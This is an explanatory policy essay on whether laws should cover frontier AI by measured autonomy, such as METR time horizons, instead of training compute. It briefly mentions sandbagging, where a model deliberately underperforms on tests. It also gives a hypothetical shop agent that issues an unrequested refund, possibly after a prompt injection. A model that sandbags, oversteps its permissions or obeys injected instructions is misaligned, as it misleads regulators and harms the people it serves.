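# Legal duties triggered by measured AI autonomy instead of training compute

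## What does it mean to tie a legal duty to measured autonomy?

Laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, need a rule for deciding which models they cover. Most use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, which gives its provider additional obligations. A 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, required reporting above 10^26 operations. *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveys rules of this type, finds that they all rely on training compute. It finds no obligation triggered by inference, the computing a model does while people use it.

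The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. A chip that performed 10^15 of these a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, and 20,000 such chips running together without a pause would need 58 days. A job of that size has to be planned. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that the state's governor requested, notes that the developer can estimate the total in advance, when it draws up its budget.

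The law could instead attach the duty to what an AI system has shown it can do without human help, such as completing long tasks, acquiring money or computing power, or replicating autonomously. Autonomous replication means setting up copies of itself and keeping them running.

Tying a legal duty to measured autonomy makes most sense for AI agents. A person still has to act on a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent may send money before anyone catches the mistake. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief, contrasts chatbots, which are confined to a text window, with agents that order groceries or coordinate warehouse logistics across several applications. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a document with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also distinguishes agents from earlier generative models by their ability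 to act.

### The five parts of a trigger

A trigger is a fact that, once established, brings a legal duty into force. The usual form is a threshold, which Bommasani and colleagues describe as a simple decision rule: anyone who exceeds a stated value of some quantity faces more scrutiny. For example, the Federal Reserve supervises US banks more closely if they have $250 billion or more in assets. A compute threshold uses training compute as the quantity, while an autonomy trigger uses measured autonomous capability.

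Besides the quantity and the threshold, a drafter has to settle who does the measuring, who bears the duty, and when the duty starts. The table breaks two triggers into these parts. One is the reporting rule in the 2023 US order, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes it. The other is an invented autonomy trigger, which reads in full: "a system that completes half of eight-hour tasks unaided must be reported".

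| Part | Compute threshold (2023 US order) | Invented autonomy trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Operations used in training | Share of tasks of a given length that a system completes without help |
| Line | 10^26 FLOP for general-purpose models | Half of all eight-hour tasks |
| Who measures | The developer, from its own figures | Unstated |
| Who bears the duty | A company developing such a model, or showing that it intends to | Unstated |
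| When the duty starts | As early as the intention to develop | Unstated, but after a test at the earliest |

The invented rule is incomplete. "Eight-hour tasks" has to mean tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, since the machine might finish in twenty minutes. Researchers call the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate its time horizon, so the rule's threshold is a time horizon of eight hours at a 50 percent success rate. "Half" requires an agreed collection of tasks to take half of. "Must be reported" does not identify who must report. If a developer releases a model that falls short of the threshold, and a start-up then builds better software around it so that it reaches the threshold, either company might owe the report.

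Who does the measuring matters a good deal. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that when regulated companies alone decide whether a rule applies to them, the result can be widespread "null compliance". Capability tests have an advantage here, because outsiders may be able to rerun an evaluation and confirm the result, whereas checking a training-compute figure may require someone to monitor the computing resources the developer used.

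An advantage of training compute as a trigger is that a developer can estimate it before training begins. The developer can measure what the model does only once there is a model to test, and its effects on the public only after release. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* therefore concludes that definitions based on capability fit poorly with rules about how companies develop a model, though a law can still use them between training and release.

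### Models, systems and the effort behind a test

The invented rule uses the word "system", which lawyers and engineers both distinguish from "model". A model is the trained network, which turns an input into an output. A system is the model together with the software, tools and permissions around it. The European Commission explains in its published answers to questions about the AI Act that a model is an essential component of a system but needs further components, such as a user interface, to become one. The Act does not define "agent", but an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and also counts as a system, so the rules for general-purpose models and the rules for systems can both apply to it.

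For long tasks, the most important component is the scaffold, the software that lets a model plan, use tools and act over many steps. Testers also call it a harness. It might pass the result of each command back to the model, keep notes on progress and start again after an error. The same model may cross the eight-hour line with one scaffold and fall short with another, even though the network itself is unchanged.

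Elicitation is a tester's effort to bring out a model's best performance, for example by giving it better instructions, better tools, more attempts or more time. A low score after weak elicitation is weak evidence of what the model can't do, because someone else may later get a higher score by trying harder. A low score can also be deliberate. This is called sandbagging, whether the developer arranges the underperformance or the model itself produces it. Training compute has neither problem, because it is a count of operations that took place during training and doesn't depend on how well the model performs in a test.

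### Three meanings of autonomy

The word "autonomy" is harder to define. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) observe in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that the field has no standard way to classify or measure it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) collects some of the methods in use. Some researchers grade an AI system by how long its tasks would take a person. Others ask whether a human is in the loop, on the loop or off it. The levels for automated vehicles depend partly on the environment in which the vehicle can operate and partly on who takes over when something goes wrong. A statute that referred to "highly autonomous" systems without defining the term would leave a court with several incompatible measures.

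"Autonomy" can refer to three different things, and naming them separately removes much of the confusion. Autonomous capability is what an AI system can accomplish without human help, as shown in a test. Granted autonomy is how much the system is allowed to do without human approval in a given deployment. Autonomous conduct is what the system has done without human direction in a recorded incident.

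*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, so the designer chooses how autonomous an agent is. The paper grades autonomy by the user's role, from lowest to highest: operator (who directs everything), collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. On this scale, even a highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action.

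Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), writing from inside ExxonMobil, make a similar division in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They compare agents to employees, who may be able to do a job and still have to ask before doing it. They rate capability and permission on separate five-level scales. The company chooses a permitted level no higher than the agent's capability level, based on how much harm an error could do, whether anyone could reverse it, and who would answer for it. An agent's commands to an industrial chemical process, unlike its commits to a code repository, can't be undone.

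In practice, the autonomy users give a system can also change separately from its capability. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports on Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving each action in about 20 percent of sessions; by 750 sessions, the share is above 40 percent. Some of the increase may come from users changing a default they never liked, but their experience with the product does not make it more capable.

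In a legal text, the phrase "operates autonomously for five hours" could refer to the time a human would need to do the work or to the time the AI system spends working. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses the first measure. It put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, at a 50 percent success rate. Anthropic's usage data uses the second. The median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code was about 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was around 42 minutes. Anthropic presents its data alongside METR's estimate but warns against comparing them directly. Its data comes from sessions in which users interrupt and the agent stops to ask questions.

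According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. These benchmarks measure what an agent can do, so a regulator could not use them to find out what it is permitted to do.

### Three cases

A model might pass the eight-hour test comfortably in a laboratory harness while the public can reach it only through a chat window with no tools. Such a model has high capability but almost no granted autonomy. Whether the law should cover it depends on the duty. The chat window is a poor reason for an exemption from a duty to report the model or secure it against theft, since the developer could connect tools next week without retraining anything. A duty to appoint someone to approve each of the model's actions would be pointless, because the chat-only model takes none.

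A short script that reads and pays incoming invoices, with full access to its owner's email and bank account, would fail every eight-hour task. Neither an autonomy trigger nor a compute threshold would catch it, yet one misread decimal point could empty the account. Feng and colleagues allow for agents of modest ability that act alone on simple, well-defined tasks. Many of those are harmless, but this script is dangerous because of its access. Under the scheme of Zheng and colleagues, the simplest tools may hold only the lowest level of permission, so a company that followed it would not approve this arrangement, though nothing technical stops an owner from giving the script full access.

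The last case is an agent that exceeded its instructions once. A shop tells it to draft replies to customers, and one night it also issues a refund. The refund proves very little about capability, since a far weaker program could have issued it. It does show an ambiguity in granted autonomy, because the shop's instructions covered only drafting while the agent's credentials also allowed refunds. A rule about permission has to specify which of the two counts. Credentials are the safer choice, since they limit what can happen. As for conduct, the log may be enough to show what the agent did without any benchmark, but it may not show whether the agent acted without human direction. If the customer's email contained hidden instructions, an attack known as prompt injection, then a human other than the shopkeeper directed the refund.

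### Which duties fit which fact

Autonomous capability is a suitable trigger for duties that apply before deployment, such as testing, reporting, securing the model and perhaps delaying its release, because the developer already has the model and can measure it. Bommasani and colleagues compare thresholds of this kind with the US limit on lead in children's products, where a laboratory tests the item for lead. Some AI companies already tie safeguards to capabilities voluntarily, in published safety frameworks that state which capabilities require which safeguards.

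Granted autonomy suits duties on operators, the businesses and people who deploy a system, because they set its permissions and are often the only ones who know them. Anthropic says that it has limited visibility into the agents its customers build, and that an agent which looks autonomous to Anthropic may have a human reviewing its work at a later stage. A law that held the developer responsible for such settings would require information the developer does not have. Because the operator can also change a setting in a minute, a certificate issued at launch would soon be out of date, so the duty has to track the settings throughout deployment.

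Autonomous conduct is a suitable trigger for incident duties, such as reporting an event, investigating it or suspending the system. One advantage of a reporting scheme, according to Bommasani and colleagues, is that regulators need not list every possible harm in advance. They recommend defining reportable events narrowly at first, so that trivial reports do not obscure important ones, and they warn that even mandatory schemes in other fields have low compliance. A limitation of incident duties is that they begin only after something has gone wrong.

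Official language does not always separate what a model can do from what someone has connected it to. The European Commission says that a model's "level of autonomy or tool use" can be decisive in designating it as a systemic risk, and that phrase could cover both.

A law can also use an easily established fact to screen for models that must be tested, and a more informative one to determine which duties finally apply. *Beyond Training* and Bommasani and colleagues both see a place for training compute as a screen, but neither would rely on it alone. Whoever drafts the law must still decide which fact should trigger regulation: the number of operations used to train a system, the work it can do alone, the freedom an operator has given it, or something it has already done.

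## Why would a law move away from training compute, and what would it lose?

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept that training compute is a poor measure of danger, but defend it as an easy way to find the models that someone should examine more closely. Heim and Koessler (2024) make this case in detail in *Training Compute Thresholds*, and a law journal article, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, reaches nearly the same conclusions.

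### The case for counting operations

The case for using training compute starts from scaling laws. Researchers have observed that as developers use more compute, a model's prediction error falls fairly steadily. Models with lower error tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Compute is therefore three steps away from risk, and Heim and Koessler stress that each step holds only loosely. For example, early versions of GPT-3 could barely add or subtract, and the ability appeared rather suddenly at around 2 × 10^22 operations.

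Training compute is easy to estimate from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so they could check a customer's figure without seeing the model's design or training data. Bommasani and colleagues, however, think outsiders could confirm a capability test more easily. Which is easier probably depends on who cooperates. A tester needs access to the model and an agreed test, while an auditor of compute needs records from whoever owns the chips. A developer with its own data centres would supply those records itself.

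A developer can estimate a training run's total compute in advance, so if it knows the run will cross the legal threshold, it can protect the model against theft from the first day of training.

A compute threshold is also easier on small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and about $70 million at 10^26. These prices are optimistic and leave out staff and earlier experiments, but even so a start-up is unlikely to cross either threshold by accident. Under a capability trigger, someone has to test a model to find out whether the rule applies to it. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece published in Transformer shortly after California's governor vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in September 2024, argues that this would mean thousands of expensive evaluations of models that nobody expects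 to be dangerous. Only the largest companies could easily afford these evaluations.

Heim and Koessler would use the compute threshold only as a first filter, as would *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. A developer that crossed it would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results would then determine most of the safeguards. The developer could drop any early precaution that turned out to be unnecessary. The US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risk in a similar way. It first checks whether contaminants exceed a set concentration, and does a fuller assessment only if they do.

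Compute's inaccuracy as a measure of risk is therefore a weak objection to using it as a filter. A stronger objection would be that it lets dangerous models through or catches so many harmless ones that the filter stops being useful.

### The falling price of a capability

Hooker (2024) criticized the thresholds in an early and much-cited paper, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. No deployed model met the US threshold of 10^26 at the time, and she objected that neither the US nor the EU had justified its choice of number. She also pointed to small models that beat much larger ones, such as Aya 23 8B, which easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent of its parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because training compute also depends on the amount of data, and a small network trained for long enough can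 use a lot of compute.

Hooker proposed setting the threshold at a percentile of the models released each year, so that it would move automatically. She paired it with a risk index that combines several measures. Heim and Koessler accept some of the problems she raised but think she misjudged the role of thresholds in regulation.

Her argument about efficiency has held up better. Improved algorithms and cleaner data reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given capability. Suppose that number falls by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years (10^26 ÷ 3²), which is barely above the European threshold and far below the old American one. If the factor were six, the model would take about 2.8 × 10^24 operations (10^26 ÷ 6²), which is below both thresholds.

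*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research that estimates a slower rate, with better algorithms contributing the equivalent of a doubling of compute every nine months, or a factor of about 2.5 a year.

| Yearly fall in the compute required | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until the requirement drops below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 30 months |
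| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |

All of these rates are uncertain. Heim and Koessler found only a few papers on the subject and no agreement on which measure of performance to hold fixed. The nine-month estimate comes from image classifiers and language models in general, so it may not apply to long tasks done without help. Progress also may not continue at a constant rate. Still, at all three rates in the table, the training compute needed for the same capability falls below the European threshold within about two and a half years.

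The effect on cost is larger because chips improve too. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. At their prices, a run that costs $70 million today would cost roughly $4 million in two years at the threefold rate and $1 million at the sixfold rate, which many more companies could afford.

A regulator could lower the compute threshold as training becomes more efficient, but the law would then cover more and more of the small developers the threshold was supposed to spare. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold and also a reason to raise it. The number of covered models would change even if the threshold stayed fixed. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26.

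California's SB 1047 dealt with the growing numbers by also requiring that the training compute cost more than $100 million. At the rental price above, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and it would buy twice that in two years or so. The condition would have spared small companies by raising the compute threshold every year, while better algorithms lowered the compute that a dangerous model needed.

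### What belongs in the count

A compute threshold also needs an agreed way to count compute. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Scaling laws describe this stage, and at the time of their proposal, the later stages usually added only about 1 percent more compute. Measuring again after every small adjustment would be a nuisance. The explanatory text of the EU's AI Act also counts later training and the generation of artificial training data.

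Whether a law counts only pre-training compute matters more now that developers make heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever worked. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, relied on it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites industry estimates that the stages after pre-training had grown to 10 or 20 percent of training compute. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites reports that xAI used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training, around 10^26 operations each. By those figures, a count of pre-training alone would miss about half of the model's training compute. But Ord also thinks the reinforcement learning may have improved Grok 4 very little, because the method can be extremely inefficient. If he is right, including it in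 the count would make the model look more capable than it is.

Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one so that it inherits some of the larger one's ability, causes a different difficulty. As *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out, it separates what the deployed model can do from the training run that first produced the capability. Suppose the large model took 2 × 10^26 operations and the small one 10^24. The small model is under both thresholds if only its own operations count. If the law adds the large model's operations to the small one's, it also covers a distilled model that has learned only to sort email.

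Ball and Ramakrishnan raise further questions. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, and lawmakers have to decide whether the repeated work counts. A model that keeps learning while people use it has no obvious end to its training. And if a company uses a covered model to discover a more efficient design, it's unclear whether a new model built on that design should also be covered. A drafter could answer any of these questions, but two US states might answer them differently, and the same model would then be covered in one and exempt in the other.

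Even when training compute is counted accurately, a developer's newest flagship model may not be the one that used the most. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the compute behind AI models, has found that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier release. That does not put GPT-5 below any legal threshold.

### Computation at run time

A model can also perform better without further training. OpenAI's o1 reasons through a problem before it answers, and OpenAI reported that the model's mathematics scores rose as it used more computation on each problem. Users can get a similar effect from other models by asking the same question many times and keeping the best answer. None of this extra computation adds to the training total, and *Beyond Training* found that existing thresholds do not count it.

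Estimates vary on how far extra inference can substitute for training compute. Ord cites an estimate that ten times more inference can improve performance as much as three to ten times more pre-training, with gains often levelling off after a few orders of magnitude. *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability which needs 10^26 training operations when the model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 when it can sample and reason at length. On the estimate Ord cites, making up that hundredfold difference would take between 100 and 16,000 times the usual inference. Someone with a few very valuable tasks might pay for the lower figure, but the higher one may be past the point where extra inference helps. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a bolder claim by an OpenAI researcher, who compared the reasoning approach to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency.

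Training compute is probably a worse guide to how long a system can work alone than to how many facts it knows. According to Ord, extra compute at inference helps most with tasks whose solutions can be checked objectively, such as some programming, and with tasks that take people a long time. A time horizon directly measures how well a system handles these long tasks.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends including inference in any measure of a model's performance. This is difficult because customers decide how much computation to use on each question after the model is trained, so the developer has no final figure to report when training ends. Total inference compute is also misleading, since a popular chatbot can use enormous amounts of computation on easy questions. A law would need the computation used per task, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes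 that developers rarely publish the information needed to estimate it.

Regulators may lose advance warning as well as an accurate number. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argues that regulators could use huge pre-training runs to predict roughly who would build the next leading model and what it would be able to do, because only a few companies could afford the chips. If progress came from other methods, more companies could take part and regulators would have less warning. He was writing in January 2025, amid reports that the latest large runs had disappointed their developers, and he acknowledged that researchers disagreed about whether pre-training had reached its limits.

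A compute threshold does not measure a model's tools and permissions. The training total is fixed when training ends, but a customer can add a web browser or a company's payment system years later. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that many of the methods developers apply after pre-training match the gain from a fivefold increase in training compute, and some match the gain from more than a twentyfold increase. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe systems in which dozens or hundreds of small models work in parallel, and they see no reason to assume such a system is safer than one large model just because each small model took less compute to train.

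A test of the whole system would detect much of this extra capability, which is one of the better reasons to prefer an autonomy trigger. The test would miss permissions, such as the invoice-paying script's access to a bank account.

### What a capability trigger would give up

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds against most of these objections. They point out that developers can apply the same software improvements to large models, where some of them work better. A small model with these improvements is therefore unlikely to overtake one trained with a hundred times more compute. To allow for methods that regulators haven't foreseen, they suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower.

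The answer works if the aim is to watch whichever models are most advanced. It is less convincing if the aim is to catch every model above a fixed level of danger, since a small model can reach that level even while larger ones stay ahead. At the threefold rate, better algorithms alone would use up a tenfold buffer in about two years. Ball and Ramakrishnan also cite OpenAI's o3-mini, which matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months. They think the mini models probably did not cross 10^26, though OpenAI has not published the figures.

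Transformer suggests fixing the threshold by also counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or inference, or by extending it to any model with capabilities similar to those of models above it. It calls the last idea "a bit of a fudge". That option is also a capability trigger, since someone would have to test the smaller models to find out which were similar.

Heim and Koessler note that small changes in the wording of a prompt can alter the result of a capability test, and that researchers use competing benchmarks for the same skill. Under a law based on such tests, a developer planning a training run could not be sure which duties it would face at the end. It could be sure under a compute threshold, and trying to stay below that threshold would usually mean accepting a weaker model.

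Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if discovering a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for one. This may be the most serious loss for a law meant to reveal what AI systems can do, because the public now depends largely on developers' own investigations.

### Covering the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law cover large AI developers as companies, regardless of their individual models' training compute or measured autonomy. Their sample text applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the amount only as an illustration.

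Ball and Ramakrishnan draw the idea of regulating the developer from finance. US law generally regulates medicines product by product, and a pill rarely becomes more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does after it leaves the factory. A bank's product can suddenly become risky if the bank's procedures fail, so many of the rules apply to the bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks. A thief might steal an important algorithm, or an employee might sabotage a safety system, and measuring a model would not reveal either danger.

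Covering companies instead of models also avoids many of the problems with counting compute. A small distilled model needs no separate threshold if its developer is already covered. The law doesn't have to define when an altered model becomes a new one, because it can require the company to report regularly on any major new capabilities it has found and to disclose big decisions between reports. The duties could be as light as publishing safety practices or as heavy as nuclear plant inspections.

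A company might try to avoid the law by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms develop frontier AI that such a split would be obvious.

Spending thresholds are less effective at covering dangerous models built by companies far behind the frontier. In the example above, a developer could reproduce a $70 million training run for about $4 million two years later. If it had no other spending, it would need 250 such runs in a year to reach the $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer to this, but they argue that the biggest developers would still need special oversight.

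They do allow capability some role. A law could impose company-wide duties on any developer that has trained at least one model above a compute threshold or, with cautious drafting, on any developer whose model clearly shows certain highly dangerous abilities. The second version could reach the $4 million developer if someone had tested its model.

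## How can the ability to complete long tasks be turned into a legal measure?

A law that applies to models based on what they can do needs a quantity that testers can measure and courts can understand. The most developed candidate is METR's time horizon, which expresses an AI system's ability in hours of human work. The number depends on the tasks METR chose, the people it timed and the success rate it requires, so writing it into a statute is less simple than it sounds.

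### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They started with 170 tasks that a computer can score. The shortest, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One task of about an hour is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and write a program that does it. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

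Next, they timed people with about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity on the tasks. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary mean. For 21 tasks without human times, they estimated the length themselves. They then ran each AI agent about eight times on each task and recorded how often it succeeded.

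Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, so the last step is to fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the success rate against the logarithm of task length. The formula is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50 percent time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When a task is as long as the horizon, t / h is 1 and p is one half. On the same curve, the horizon for any other success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

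For example, METR (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon on the original tasks as 289 minutes and its 80 percent horizon as 27 minutes. The odds of success are 4 to 1 at 27 minutes and even at 289 minutes, which is 10.7 times longer. So 10.7^β must equal 4, which makes β about 0.58. Each doubling of task length therefore cuts the odds by about a third (a slope of 0.4 per doubling in log-odds). The curve predicts 43 percent success on eight-hour tasks and 23 percent on 40-hour tasks. Both predictions are calculated from the two published horizons rather than measured, and the second goes beyond the longest task in the suite, which takes about 30 hours.

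The success rate matters as much as the number of hours. GPT-5's 50 percent horizon on the original tasks was a little over two and a quarter hours, about half of Opus 4.5's. Its 80 percent horizon was 25 minutes, only two minutes shorter than Opus 4.5's, according to a forum comment by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. A legal threshold of four hours at 50 percent would therefore have covered Opus 4.5 but not GPT-5, while one of 20 minutes at 80 percent would have covered both. A legislature that wanted near-certain success might prefer 95 percent, where the curve for Opus 4.5 gives a horizon of about two minutes, but Kwa and colleagues warn that they have too little data to measure horizons confidently at rates that high.

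A model may always succeed on some tasks at its 50 percent horizon and always fail on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A statute that refers to "half of eight-hour tasks" should therefore specify whether that means half the tasks or half the attempts.

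Under this formula, a model's horizon can fall when its results improve, which is a problem for a legal trigger. A note by METR (2026) on its modelling choices describes an experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours. When the data were changed so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell to nine hours, even though the altered results were strictly better. The occasional failures on easy tasks had kept the curve shallow, and without them it could drop more steeply. If the legal threshold were ten hours, a developer could escape regulation by fixing its model's failures on easy tasks.

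A regulator could avoid this by giving every model the same slope, since extra successes could then only raise the horizon. METR also found that a shared slope predicted results on unseen tasks better than the alternatives it tried. The regulator could instead drop the curve and base the rule on the share of eight-hour tasks the system completes, though that would require enough tasks of that length. METR's January 2026 suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them.

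### From four minutes to more than 16 hours

That suite, called Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. METR added new ones, removed some that were confusing or easy to cheat on, and remeasured 14 models. The table shows 50 percent horizons for some of the leading models.

| Model | Release | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
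| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | – | At least 16 hours |

The Time Horizon 1.1 figures up to Opus 4.5 predate a March 2026 correction that lowered recent estimates by up to 20 percent. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, so the last row is a lower bound.

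Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon of leading models had doubled every 207 days since 2019. Using the 2026 suite, METR estimated a long-run doubling time of 196 days, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. A horizon grows about 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, and about 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

METR updated its tests again in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report.

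These changes are good for research but cause problems for a statute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell four minutes short of a one-hour threshold on the original suite and met it exactly on the next one, though the model had not changed. If a law named one edition, that edition would soon be too easy. In a progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) already described the 1.1 suite as nearly saturated. If the law referred to METR's current edition, a private non-profit could change who the law covers by adding or removing tasks. A government agency could approve each edition before it took legal effect, which would leave the choice with a public body but add delay.

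### A fixed line or a moving one

If a legislature had set a fixed threshold for the 50 percent horizon in March 2025, when METR first published the method, models would have passed even a 16-hour threshold within 14 months. The longest horizon on METR's chart passed one hour in April 2025, when METR added Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3; four hours in December, when it added Opus 4.5; and 16 hours in May 2026, when it added Mythos Preview.

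Forecasters have not done much better at choosing numbers in advance. In January 2026, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, predicted that the leading model's time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this already looked much too conservative, because Opus 4.6's horizon had been measured at around 12 hours.

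Models would take longer to reach a higher threshold. Kwa and colleagues pay special attention to one month of work, or 167 hours. If Mythos Preview's horizon was 16 hours, leading models would need another 3.4 doublings to reach 167. That would take about 22 months at METR's long-run rate and about ten months at the rate since 2024. Testing models against this threshold would require tasks that take a person a month, and someone would have to pay skilled people to do them.

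A fixed threshold can still be valid after models have crossed it. If systems with a four-hour horizon are dangerous, a law should cover all of them, however many there are. But one, four and 16 hours are round numbers, and nobody has shown that danger rises sharply at any of them. Once every new leading model exceeds the threshold, it no longer distinguishes between them. Its main effect is then to bring in smaller developers as they catch up, and each of them has to pay for the test.

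The effect of moving the line also depends on where it is. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. For a legislature, the choice between setting the line at five minutes and setting it at 25 would make very little difference.

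The law could instead raise the threshold on a schedule. Suppose it had started at one hour in February 2025 and doubled at METR's long-run rate. A year later it would have been about 3.6 hours, and Opus 4.6 would have been far above it. At the faster rate since 2024, the threshold would have been about 17 hours, which would have exempted every model METR had measured, including Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon. Both rates come from the same METR release, so a legislature could have picked either in good faith.

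With a relative threshold, lawmakers don't have to predict how fast time horizons will grow. For example, the law could cover any system whose horizon is at least half as long as the longest measured in the past year. Hooker's proposal to set compute thresholds at a percentile of each year's models works similarly.

A relative line also cancels out some measurement errors. If METR has overestimated how long the tasks take people, it has overestimated every model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error as large as the ordinary variation between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. With an error of that size, the true horizon of Opus 4.5 could be anywhere from about 2.3 to 12 hours, so it could fall on either side of a four-hour line. GPT-5 would still have about two-thirds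 of the horizon of Opus 4.5, because the same error would affect both. The doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the reanalysis.

A relative line has two drawbacks. The first is that the regulator needs an up-to-date figure for the best system, and METR's chart is a poor source for one. METR tells readers not to treat the chart as a complete record, and after its May 2026 update it still had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A line set at half the best system's figure also can't be calculated when that figure is "at least 16 hours". The second and more serious drawback is that the law stops covering old models as new ones improve. A model that could run a long cyberattack last year can still run it this year, and more people may have copies. A relative line therefore suits duties meant to keep the government informed about the most advanced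 systems, such as reporting. Duties to prevent a particular harm, such as protecting a model against theft, need a fixed line, and someone has to justify where it is set.

### What the hours leave out

The phrase "tasks that take a skilled person eight hours" is imprecise, because a skilled person who already knows the project works much faster than one who doesn't. Kwa and colleagues found that on a small set of METR's own programming problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor eight hours might therefore take a maintainer 27 to 96 minutes. METR's figures are closer to the contractor's time, and a statute that used them would have to specify that.

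The tasks are also almost all technical. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer. METR found similar exponential growth in these areas but very different horizons, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A system with an eight-hour horizon in programming might have a horizon of a few minutes in another job.

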